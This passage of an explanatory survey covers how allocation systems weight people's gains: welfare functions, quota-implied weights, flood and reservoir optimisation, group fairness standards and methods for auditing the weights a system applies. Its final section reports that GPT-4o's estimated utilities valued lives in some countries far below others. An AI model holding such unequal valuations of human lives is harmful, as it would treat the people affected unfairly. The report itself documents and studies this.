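| ½ | ½ | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 11 |
| 0 (Nash) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.62, 0.62 | 6.8 |
| −∞ (maximin) | ∞ | 0.18, 0.36, 0.73, 0.73 | 5.8 |

The Nash rule gives everyone a half chance whatever their gains, even an applicant who would gain 800, because rescaling one person's gains never changes how the rule ranks the options. A clinic that wanted to favour some people under this rule would have to give them larger weights.

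Maximin gives every applicant the same expected gain, about 1.45, by giving the smallest chance of treatment to the applicant who would benefit most and the largest chances to the two who would benefit least. The calculation doesn't measure how well off anyone is, so these chances don't necessarily favour the badly off, even though they appear to. An applicant may gain only 2 because the treatment hardly works for them or because they are already healthy.

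To give priority to the worse off, the objective has to score each person's final level of well-being, which is their level without a place plus their expected gain from one. Suppose the four applicants start at 2, 10, 16 and 4, so that the applicant with the most to gain is also the worst off.

| Rule applied to final well-being | Chances | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 12 |
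| Nash | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Maximin, with ties broken by the next worst off | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 10 |

The first applicant's chance under maximin rises from 0.18 to 1, while that of the third applicant, who starts at 16, falls from 0.73 to 0. Giving priority to the worst off also reduces expected gain by only 2 units here, instead of more than 6.

*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* assumes in its main results that anyone without the resource has a utility of zero. This is reasonable when the resource is the only thing at stake, but false for a family applying for housing or a district without a flood wall. An appendix corrects this by giving each person one average utility with the resource and another without it. It also excludes anyone the resource would very probably harm.

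### Learning the gains while giving out places

An agency rarely knows in advance how much each person will gain. The same paper proposes an algorithm, SWF-UCB, for cases in which k resources arrive in every round and go to the same n people, such as weekly visits by a community health worker. It works as follows:

1. Serve everyone once, in turn, to get a first observation of each person's gain.
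2. For each person, take the average gain so far and add a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as observations accumulate.
3. Treat these optimistic estimates as the true gains and calculate the chances that maximise the chosen welfare function.
4. Draw exactly k people, using a method that gives each person the chance calculated in step 3.
5. Observe the gains of the people served, update their estimates and return to step 2.

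Optimism, a standard way to make a program collect information, gives a high estimate to a person with few observations. That estimate raises the person's chance of being served under the utilitarian rule but lowers it under maximin applied to gains. Maximin therefore makes the program collect information more slowly about the people it has the least data on.

The paper measures performance by regret, the welfare the program loses while learning, compared with the best fixed set of chances. After T rounds, the regret is at most roughly n + √(nkT), multiplied by a constant for the welfare function and some logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(nkT) by more than such factors.

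In simulations with 50 people and between 1,000 and 256,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the square root of the number of rounds for all three families. It was highest when the number of resources was neither very small nor close to the number of people. For maximin, it peaked at about 20 resources and then fell sharply, since few mistakes are possible when nearly everyone gets a resource. The Nash rule had almost no regret, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the program has nothing to learn if its decisions ignore people's gains.

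The method can also help an agency decide when to stop experimenting. It calculates a range for the welfare of each policy that remains valid however often officials check it. If one policy's range lies entirely above another's, the agency can adopt the first with a known risk of error.

### The weight that a quota implies

A designer can also leave the objective unweighted and reserve a share of the budget for a favoured group. This produces a weight too, although nobody has to write it down. Suppose the program maximises total benefit, subject to a limit on spending and a minimum amount that must go to the group. Two quantities describe the solution:

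- λ is the extra benefit from another pound in the budget.
- μ is the extra benefit from moving one pound out of the reserved amount.

Outside the group, the program funds projects that return at least λ per pound. Inside the group, a project also helps to meet the minimum, which is worth μ per pound, so a return of λ − μ is enough. An equity weight w on the group's benefits would have the same effect if w × (λ − μ) = λ, which gives

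w = λ / (λ − μ)

This is the return on the last project funded outside the group divided by the return on the last one funded inside it. Optimisation software usually reports λ and μ with the solution, as shadow prices or dual values.

Suppose an agency has £60 million, every project costs £10 million, and half the money has to go to poor areas. The available projects have these returns per pound:

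| Project | In poor areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4.5 |

The agency funds the best three projects in each column. The third project returns 3 in poor areas and 5 elsewhere, so the quota acts like a weight of 5/3, or about 1.67, on benefits in poor areas. Without the quota, the agency would have funded the fourth project elsewhere instead of the third in poor areas, and gained an extra £15 million of benefit.

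Projects come in whole units, so any weight between 1.5 and 2.5 would give the same list. Above 1.5, the third poor-area project ranks ahead of the fourth project elsewhere, and below 2.5, the fourth poor-area project stays out. An agency should publish that range instead of a single figure. The implied weight also changes with the budget. With £40 million, the last projects funded would return 4 and 7, and the implied weight would be 1.75. If the third and fourth projects in poor areas each returned only 0.5, the £60 million quota would imply a weight of 10, even though no one had chosen it.

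The implied weight has to be calculated from benefits per pound of cost, but England ranks schemes by benefits minus costs, divided by the grant. If the grant covers the whole cost, scores of 3 and 5 mean benefits of £4 and £6 per pound, so the implied weight is 6/4, or 1.5.

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, object that maximising efficiency under a limit on inequity gives no principled way to regulate the trade-off between the two. They are right that the limit itself doesn't justify any particular trade-off. But once the problem is solved, the limit's shadow price shows what the trade-off was, and officials who find it unacceptable can change the limit.

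### Four ethical rules on the Rhine

Unlike clinic places, flood defences can harm other areas, because protecting one area can push water into another. After a severe flood in 2002, the German state of Saxony strengthened its embankments along the Elbe. In the 2013 flood, Saxony's losses were about 86 per cent lower than in 2002, while those of Saxony-Anhalt, downstream, were about 10 per cent higher. *Efficient or Fair?* (Ciullo, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the downstream loss to the new protection upstream.

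They then studied the same kind of conflict on the lower Rhine, where the river crosses from Germany into the Netherlands and splits into several branches. Their model covered four Dutch and two German areas, with 70 places where an embankment might fail. A plan could raise embankments by up to a metre, carry out any of 156 projects to give the river more room, and change how much water flows into each branch. Dutch spending could not exceed €1 billion. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines good plans, searched for the best ones under four sets of objectives:

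| Objectives | What the program tried to achieve |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | The lowest total of investment and expected damage in each country |
| Constrained cost-benefit | The same, with no area's risk above its present level |
| "Egalitarian" | Low total costs and equal reductions in damage |
| "Prioritarian" | Low total costs and equal percentage reductions in damage |

Under the plain cost-benefit objective, about half the plans raised the risk in the Dutch IJssel valley. These plans relied heavily on redirecting water between river branches, which costs nothing in the model. Adding the constraint prevented the increase, and the plans stayed closer to the present division of water. The constraint resembles the principle in the European Union's Floods Directive that one area's measures should not significantly increase risk upstream or downstream. But it only stops people from becoming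 worse off, so areas with low initial risk could still get very little from the plan.

The egalitarian plans required more investment and left more expected damage than the cost-benefit plans, and some cost more in total than doing nothing new. The prioritarian plans also required more investment, but their expected damage was close to that of the cost-benefit plans, and they were never the worst of the four for any area.

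The egalitarian result may be partly due to how Ciullo and colleagues wrote the objective. Their printed formula compares each Dutch area's risk reduction with the sum of the other three areas' reductions, though the average would be the natural comparison. If all four areas cut their expected damage by €10 million, the formula gives each a gap of €20 million before scaling. All four gaps are zero only if no area's risk falls. If the program used the formula as printed, the objective penalised protection itself, and the poor results are weak evidence of what equal reductions would cost.

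Their labels also differ from the usual philosophical meanings. Both rules use an area's expected damage in euros, not how well its residents live. Suppose an agency could remove 30 per cent of the total expected damage in the three districts, or $525,000 a year, and divide the reduction as it liked. Equal percentage cuts would give A $270,000 and C $90,000. Equal dollar cuts would give each district $175,000, which is 58 per cent of C's damage and 19 per cent of A's. The "egalitarian" rule would therefore reduce damage in the poorest district by more than the "prioritarian" one.

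Ciullo and colleagues compared the plans using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. The prioritarian plans had the lowest Gini for the damage that remained, while the egalitarian plans had the lowest for the damage avoided. An agency that promises an equal distribution of flood risk therefore has to say whether it means remaining damage or avoided damage.

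The search also showed that an optimiser can guarantee a constraint only for the events it simulates. To save computing time, the algorithm tested each plan against only ten large floods, and the researchers then tested the best plans against 2,500. Some prioritarian plans that had met the no-increase constraint in the search raised the risk in the IJssel valley in the larger test. An agency should therefore check the final plan against many more events than the optimiser used.

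### Learned control of reservoirs and shared water

Reinforcement learning has similar difficulties, but the distributional choices are often harder to find because they are part of the reward. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for learning programs, the reward for running a dam has five components, for matters such as unmet demand and flooding. Whoever creates the environment sets a coefficient for each. If the people short of water are farmers and the people at risk of flooding live in a town, the ratio of two coefficients determines how much harm to one group is acceptable to prevent a given harm to the other.

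*MARLIN* (2025), a system for controlling several reservoirs together, gives each place an explicit weight. Its safety objective counts how often the water at each reservoir exceeds a safe level and multiplies the count by a priority for populated areas. If the priority were proportional to the number of households, 20 floods in a village of 50 households would count the same as one flood in a district of 1,000. This avoids the bias of property values by treating households equally, but it ignores the depth of the water and how well people can recover.

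Planners can choose the weights after training. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, modelled monthly releases from four dams on the Nile over 20 years, with four objectives. Two concern Egypt (its irrigation shortfall and the water level at the High Aswan Dam), one is Sudan's irrigation shortfall, and one is Ethiopia's hydropower. The program returns a set of policies, each of which does better than any other on at least one objective, and the governments can negotiate over them. This suits a dispute in which no government would accept weights from an engineer. But equal weights for all four objectives, which may seem neutral, would give Egypt twice as much weight as Sudan or Ethiopia. And since each objective covers a whole country, the results don't show which farmers go short of water.

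The learning programs performed worse than a specialised method that water engineers already use, which searches directly for good release rules. Osika and colleagues compared them by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. The best of three learning programs reached 68 per cent of the specialised method's score, and the others reached 10 per cent or less. The specialised method also found 327 policies on average, compared with 41 for the best learner. If a program misses part of the range, negotiators may wrongly rule out a compromise because the program didn't find it.

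Other systems reward equality directly. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) studies water sharing among four villages and defines equity as 1 minus the Gini index of water per person. Counting people instead of villages is sensible because villages differ in size. But the measure faces the levelling-down objection, since the score rises if the best-supplied village loses its extra water and no one gains. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) combines a fairness score with total utility, which discourages losses that benefit no one, though whether it rules them out depends on how the two are weighted.

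A low Gini index can be a sign of failure. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a learned program shared out a common resource among players who could sustain it or let it collapse. In simulated games, the program produced a surplus about 150 per cent higher than the best fixed rule, proportional sharing, and with less inequality. Equal sharing had a lower Gini than the program, but partly because the resource had collapsed and nobody got anything. The researchers hadn't trained the program to seek equality, yet in games that lasted to the end, higher surpluses went with more equal shares. This is encouraging for fisheries or shared wells, where the supply depends on people's cooperation. It is less relevant to a reservoir, because how people share the water doesn't affect rainfall.

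When allocation happens over time, the designer must also choose between maximising the welfare of expected returns and maximising expected welfare. According to *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program has to do the first, because maximising expected welfare can't ensure fairness. The two objectives differ when the welfare function is curved, but mathematics alone can't settle the choice, which is whether to judge prospects or results.

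Repeated decisions also require a record of what people received before. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) discounts past allocations. With a factor of 0.9 per season, water from ten seasons ago would count for about a third of its original amount. Discounting keeps the record small enough for the program to handle, but the factor also determines how long a village can expect compensation after a bad decade.

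### Welfare objectives and equal rates between groups

Much research on fairness in AI compares groups, such as men and women, instead of adding up welfare. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, examine three common standards. Demographic parity requires a program to select the same share of each group. Equalised odds, in the version they use, requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Predictive rate parity requires the same share of those selected in each group to be qualified.

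None of these standards measures how much selection helps anyone or how much rejection hurts. Chen and colleagues therefore ask which of them would follow from maximising welfare. In their model, a person has a baseline well-being b and gains a if selected. Selecting that person raises the alpha-fairness score by

[(a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)] / (1 − α), or ln(a + b) − ln b if α = 1

The program selects the people with the largest increases until it runs out of places. For example, suppose a member of the majority has a baseline of 2 and a gain of 1, and a member of a disadvantaged group has a baseline of 1 and a gain of 0.6. The utilitarian rule selects the first. At α = 1 the increases are 0.41 and 0.47, so the rule selects the second. The two tie at an α of about 0.78.

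In the paper's first scenario, disadvantaged people gain somewhat less from selection on average than the majority does. When the program selects 60 per cent of the population, an α of 0.833 produces demographic parity. The Nash rule (α = 1) usually selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the majority, so someone who accepts that rule should conclude that equal selection rates give the disadvantaged group too little help.

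The result is different if selection can do harm, as when a family loses its home because it can't repay a mortgage. In another scenario, where selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, no value of α produces parity when the program selects 80 per cent of everyone. This is because equal selection rates would require it to select people who would be better off without the loan.

If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, a model can satisfy equalised odds only by selecting exactly the qualified people, so the standard adds no fairness requirement beyond accuracy. Chen and colleagues find predictive rate parity useful mainly when a program selects many more people than are qualified, which they think is uncommon.

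These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that everyone in a group has the same baseline, that gains are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and that the program has all these values. A real agency has to estimate baselines and gains, and if it underestimates one group's gains, decisions based on a welfare objective will repeat the error. Equal selection rates are a crude standard, but an auditor can check them without estimating anyone's well-being. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* acknowledges that fairness between protected groups may need constraints in addition to a welfare function.

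*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Viviano and Bradic that avoids levelling down. The method first discards every policy that could be changed to make one group better off without making another worse off, then chooses the remaining policy with the least unfairness between groups. An agency using this method could not equalise approval rates just by rejecting more people from the better-off group.

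### Weighting the training errors or the decision

Many allocation systems have two parts, a model that makes predictions and a rule that acts on them. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, distinguish between adding welfare to the model's training and adding it to the decision step. They tried both on a German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit. An ordinary model classified 70 per cent of people under 35 as good risks, and 82 per cent of older people. Among those who really were good risks, the figures were 82 and 91 per cent.

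For the decision step, they divided a fixed fund among applicants, valuing each loan at the amount lent times the predicted probability of repayment. The Nash rule gave a more equal division between age groups than the utilitarian rule did, but only because its division didn't depend on the predictions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the repayment probabilities drop out of the Nash calculation. The best plan under that rule gives everyone the same amount, up to what they asked for, even if one applicant is almost certain to default. As in the four-applicant problem, the remedy is to include in the objective how well off each applicant would be without the loan.

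To train their model, Chen and Hooker subtracted a multiple of the welfare score from the usual error. This narrowed the gaps between age groups and reduced accuracy only slightly. When the welfare score had enough weight, all four welfare functions they tried narrowed the gaps, including the plain sum, which gives no priority to the worse off. A small gap between groups is therefore no evidence that a system gives them priority.

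A simpler idea is to multiply each training error by the person's equity weight. This often does less than its designers expect. If the model minimises weighted squared errors, its best prediction for cases with the features X is

E[w × Y | X] / E[w | X]

where Y is the true outcome. When the weight depends only on features in X, it cancels, and the best prediction is the ordinary average of Y. The weights then matter only if the model is too simple or has too little data to fit everyone well. In that case they shift accuracy towards poorer people, which may be worthwhile. But they don't make the agency give poor people more, because an accurate forecast of $300 of damage is still $300.

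When the weight depends on something missing from the model's inputs, the predictions become biased. Suppose two homes look identical to a model that has no income data. A flood would cause $900 of damage to one, whose owner has a weight of 0.5, and $300 to the other, whose owner has a weight of 2. The average damage is $600, but the weighted model predicts $420 for each home. An agency that used these predictions to budget for repairs would set aside $840 when it needed $1,200. Adding income to the model would remove the bias.

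A third method trains the model on the consequences of its errors. In *Building Socially-Equitable Public Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider a public forecast that many users act on, such as a prediction of disease outbreaks. They measure each user's loss as how much worse the decision based on the forecast is than the best possible decision. They then train the model to minimise the sum of each user's average loss raised to the power q + 1. When q is 0, the model minimises the total loss. Larger values give more weight to the users who lose most, the opposite of how q works in the power mean. They prove that raising q from 0 to 1 makes the losses more equal, as measured by their variance.

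This has a real advantage when data are scarce, because some errors never change a decision. With logarithmic weights, the agency in the three-district example needs good estimates for B and C, whose weighted totals are close, much more than for A. But the method equalises the costs of bad forecasts, not people's well-being, and in dollars it can favour the rich. Compare two forecasting models by the avoidable cost to an average household each year:

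| | Cost in A | Cost in C | Sum (q = 0) | Sum of squares (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $90 | $40 | 130 | 9,700 |
| Second model | $80 | $55 | 135 | 9,425 |

At q = 1 the method selects the second model, which helps A at the expense of C. Households in A have the largest dollar losses because they own more, so the method treats them as the users in greatest need. If the agency first applies equity weights of 0.5 in A and 2 in C, the first model is better at both values of q. Liu and colleagues allow additional weights on users, so the designer can make this correction.

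For most public agencies, it is better to apply the distributional rule at the decision step than to train it into the model. Developers can then train the model to forecast accurately for every group, and other offices can use the forecasts without a hidden equity weight in them. Officials can also compare several rules on the same predictions. If the agency changes η from 1.0 to 1.4, it only has to rerun the ranking, whereas it would have to retrain and retest a model trained with the old value.

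## Checking which weights a working system applies

The equity weights a system applies in practice may differ from those in its specification. A cap, a biased forecast or a badly chosen target can change how much a person's gain counts, and a language model may have no written weights. An auditor can infer the weights from the system's choices, much as economists infer what people value from what they buy.

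### Finding the point of indifference

The most direct method uses invented cases:

1. Write two cases that differ only in who gains and by how much. Keep the cost and the number of households the same.
2. Ask the system to choose between them, or compare their scores.
3. Change the benefit in one case until the choice switches.
4. Divide one benefit by the other at that point. If $900 in district A ties with $225 in district C, a dollar in C counts four times as much.
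5. Repeat with other incomes and other amounts, and compare the ratios with the stated rule.

If the agency uses the standard formula for equity weights, the ratio also gives the elasticity:

η = ln(weight ratio) / ln(income ratio)

η is 1 if the system gives a household on $30,000 four times the weight of one on $120,000, and 0.5 if it gives twice the weight.

Suppose an agency has announced an η of 1.4, and an auditor gets these results:

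| Districts compared | Tie expected from the stated rule | Tie the auditor finds | Recovered weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $900 in A, $341 in B | $900 in A, $900 in B | 1.0 |
| B and C | $550 in B, $208 in C | $550 in B, $208 in C | 2.64 |
| A and C | $900 in A, $129 in C | $900 in A, $341 in C | 2.64 |

The formula affects the comparison between B and C but not the one between A and B. That pattern fits a floor like FEMA's, which raises A's weight from 0.38 to 1. The floor changes the decision, because it brings A's total to $900,000, above C's $792,000. An auditor who had tested only B against C would have missed the floor.

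A ranking formula gives the same answer every time, but a language model may not, so the auditor has to repeat each pair and find how large A's benefit must be for the model to choose each case half the time. If the model chooses C in 80 per cent of trials when A's benefit is twice as large as C's, and in 20 per cent when it is eight times as large, the two cases tie when A's benefit is about four times as large. Half the trials should list A first and half C first, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

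The test should also start from the raw data, such as water depths and building types, rather than from the benefit estimates. If the forecasting model underestimates damage in C by 20 per cent, a stated weight of 2.64 works like a weight of 2.11, and testing only the final formula would not reveal the error.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

Outsiders often can't run the system and have only a list of who got what, but they can use these past decisions to set limits on the weights. If an agency funded a scheme worth $300 per household in C instead of an equally expensive one worth $550 in B, it treated a dollar in C as worth at least $1.83 in B. If it also chose the scheme in B over one worth $150 per household in C, it treated a dollar in C as worth at most $3.67 in B.

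Finding these limits requires knowing the benefits, which may differ greatly between people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method that estimates the benefits first, in *What Do Policies Value?*. They point out that a programme that puts poor households first might give them a higher weight, or it might weight everyone equally and rank poor households first because they gain more. It might also give rich households a higher weight, if poor households gain so much more that they still come first.

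In their model, the value of serving household i is

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (β₁Δvᵢ₁ + β₂Δvᵢ₂ + … + α)

Here w is the welfare weight for a household with characteristics xᵢ, each Δv is the programme's effect on one outcome, each β is the value of that outcome, and α is the value of serving a household regardless of the programme's effect. The analyst estimates the effects from a trial, then finds the weights and values that best explain the ranking. The chance that a household comes next in the ranking is its exp(ΔSᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ΔS) over all households not yet ranked.

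Björkegren and colleagues applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about 197 pesos a month. The programme ranked households by a poverty score, and its staggered start across 506 villages served as the trial. The figures below are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent more.

| Characteristic | Effect on rank, 1999 score | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Weight in a 2023 survey of residents |
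|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logarithm of income | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| One more member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The score ranked indigenous households much higher than others, but they also gained much more from the money. Adjusting for this larger gain puts their implied weight about 16 per cent below that of other households. Doubling a household's income reduced its weight by about 12 per cent under the 1999 score and 5 per cent under its 2003 replacement. The 2003 score therefore gave less priority to low incomes, though its weights for income and indigenous status were closer to what residents said they wanted.

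Official documents named children's health and schooling as aims of the programme, but Björkegren and colleagues attribute less than 1 per cent of its implied value to these outcomes. They attribute about 45 per cent to higher consumption and 55 per cent to providing the transfer at all.

The method depends on the assumption, which the data can't confirm, that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not the weight the household receives. For PROGRESA, these included the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. The weight on indigenous households is negative if consumption is measured in logarithms and positive if it is measured in pesos. The evidence that the programme disfavoured indigenous households is therefore weak, but under both measures the ranking alone exaggerates how much the programme favoured them. The method also can't recover motives, because officials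 may have had different beliefs about who would benefit.

### When the system predicts the wrong thing

A system can apply its stated weights correctly but to the wrong quantity. The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program excluded Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients had better access to care and sought treatment more often, so they cost more at the same level of illness.

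The program would have passed an ordinary accuracy check because, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The error works like a hidden weight. If one group spends 30 per cent less than another at every level of illness, ranking people by spending is the same as multiplying that group's need by 0.7 and then ranking everyone by need.

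Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a better target would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports. They later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats their caveat that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

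Auditors can look for this failure by comparing the needs of people with the same score, using a more direct measure such as the number of active chronic conditions. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, the target is wrong for that group. The test doesn't need much data. AEquity, a later tool for detecting such distortions, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets using 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available records.

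A flood agency would make the same mistake if it trained a damage model on insurance claims. Suppose two streets each suffer $1 million of damage, but every home in the richer street is insured and only half the homes in the poorer one are. Claims would total $1 million in the richer street and about $500,000 in the poorer one. Comparing the model's predictions with surveyors' reports for a few dozen uninsured homes would reveal the underestimate.

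### Ranking by need or by benefit

A system can measure need or benefit accurately and still rank families by the wrong one. Ranking by benefit suits an agency that wants to do the most good, while ranking by need suits one that has promised to serve the worst off. An auditor can test which one a system uses by comparing pairs of families. The auditor first keeps their need equal and raises the expected benefit to one family, then keeps their expected benefit equal and raises one family's need. If only the second change affects the choice, the system ranks by need.

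Choosing the most deprived recipients can give very different results from choosing those who would gain most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a charity's cash transfers to 4,749 eligible households in rural Kenya. They used machine learning to predict each household's consumption without the transfer and its gain from receiving it. Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the most deprived half than in the half with the largest gains, but the average effect on consumption was 64 per cent larger in the high-gain half.

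Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues then asked whom a planner would choose under welfare functions with different degrees of concern for the poor. Across a conventional range of these functions, including one equivalent to logarithmic utility, the planner chose at least as many of the high-gain households as of the most deprived. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that targeting deprivation alone is generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner. In the published version (2025), they made an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". The exception matters because maximin is such a preference and some agencies must by law serve the worst off first.

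The choice of prediction method also affected the results. Simple regression selected poorer households, but they gained far less than it had predicted. An agency that switches from targeting need to targeting predicted benefit can therefore do worse on both need and benefit if its predictions are poor.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, found that this problem is common. They reanalysed five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, class sizes in Tennessee and two medical treatments. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people at the same risk. When Sharma and Wilder gave the model partial information about the outcomes, so that it could predict gains accurately, targeting by gain did much better than targeting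 by risk, usually even when they gave extra weight to people at high risk. In most of the trials, the information that agencies would really have was not enough to predict gains accurately.

Need is easier to predict than gain because agencies can observe what happens to people who get no help. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a service, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that past records can't show how much each person gained. The best test is a small pilot in which the agency gives places at random to people across the full range of scores, then compares the average gain in each score band. If the gain rises steadily with need, ranking by need and ranking by gain give the same order, and the agency can use the simpler ranking by need.

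### Gaps that widen as places run out

A ranking that looks acceptable when there are plenty of places can produce large relative differences between groups when there are few. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses systems that serve everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each need housing. The top category has 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, and everyone else has lower priority.

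| Places | First group housed | Second group housed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 27.4% | 22.6% | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 6.0 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 | 4.00 |

With 50 places, the gap in percentage points is slightly smaller than with 1,000. A manager who monitors only that gap would see no deterioration, even though someone in the first group is now four times as likely to get a home.

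Moon and Guha use shelter data from a large North American city to compare refugees with other residents. If families get priority over single adults and only 5 per cent of people get housing, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of others are housed. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26 per cent more likely to get housing. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults reduces that relative difference to 13 per cent.

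A high ratio doesn't prove that a rule is unfair. In the shelter example, it comes from a decision to house families first, which many people would defend. The reserved shares are also arbitrary, and in Moon and Guha's simplified version, places that one category can't use stay empty. But officials should know about the ratio before a budget cut. They can rerun the ranking with half the present number of places, then with a tenth, and publish each group's rate alongside both measures of the gap.

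### Rules that one record can swing

Some welfare functions are so sensitive to low values that a typing error can decide the result. Suppose one plan gives each of 1,000 people a well-being of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second gives each of them 0.4. A clerk entering the data for the first plan mistakenly records 0.001 for one person. The sum falls by only 0.1 per cent, so the utilitarian rule still chooses the first plan. Maximin, which compares the lowest values, switches to the second. A rule that multiplies everyone's well-being still chooses the first plan, but it would choose the second if the mistaken entry were zero, because the product would then be zero.

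An auditor can test for this by altering one record at a time, within the range of plausible errors, and counting how often the decision changes. If it changes often, the agency should check the lowest values by hand or use a less extreme rule.

Sensitivity to single records is also a privacy problem, because a decision that depends on one person's record can reveal that record. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* uses a standard of privacy under which a change in one person's record may alter that person's own result but must have little effect on other people's. To meet this standard, the program counts how many people fall into each band of well-being and adds random noise to the running totals. It then sets a cutoff low enough that it will almost certainly stay within budget, and tells each person only their own result.

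The noise matters most for small groups. An error of five people in a count is 0.5 per cent of a district of 1,000 but 10 per cent of a village of 50. The paper finds that the level of privacy has little effect on whether an agency should choose individuals or serve whole areas. Serving areas works better when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual well-being is hard to predict. An agency that can't trust its individual records may therefore do better to serve whole areas.

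### Language models that divide scarce goods

An audit is more necessary when a system uses a language model, because small changes to a request can alter the distributional rule. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human participants. Each problem involved dividing a few items, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. They gave each model each problem 100 times.

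People often chose the division with the least inequality, but the models rarely did unless it had some other attractive property. When the researchers instead gave the models a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. A test that offers ready-made options may therefore measure a preference that a system doesn't apply when it has to write its own plans. The models also tended to maximise total value unless the instructions asked for fairness.

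Copying people's choices would not always be an improvement. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, a perfectly equal division requires throwing away an item and gives two people 35 each, while another division gives them 45 and 65. A model that always chose the most equal division would leave both people worse off in this case, which is known as levelling down.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones are also sensitive to instructions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested models that choose recipients and varied how much they could write before deciding. When the instructions limited them to short explanations or a single sentence, fairness fell and return on investment rose across the models. An agency that shortened the answers to save money could therefore change who gets help.

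The best evidence on whether models agree with people comes from a more recent paper, *Fair Like Us?*, which put models in the same situations as 150 people. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and judged ten divisions. The models judged their own share and did not allocate anything, so the study measures their sense of fairness more than their behaviour as planners. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would match a person's answer half the time. The models' answers matched the corresponding person's in 55 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 61 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 67 per cent for Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model.

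Wording mattered here as well. Models that could see everyone's items tended to reason about fair shares or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but reasoned about their own gain when asked whether to keep the share or swap it. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, although some people did. Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to give the most common answer, which would erase minority views about fairness.

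Disagreement among people limits what a comparison between their choices and a system's can show. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models in healthcare decisions, notes that people's answers about who should get a kidney are diverse and unstable. An agency should therefore ask the same people the same questions twice and use how often their answers match as the benchmark. The design is practical for housing too. Pokharel and colleagues, who gave models the same kind of task, cite a 2022 study in which 458 online participants each compared ten pairs of homeless households.

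### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers have tried to recover a model's weights on whole populations. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated utilities for outcomes such as saving a given number of lives in a given country. For each country or group X, it fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are different for each group. It then calculated how many lives in one group have the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

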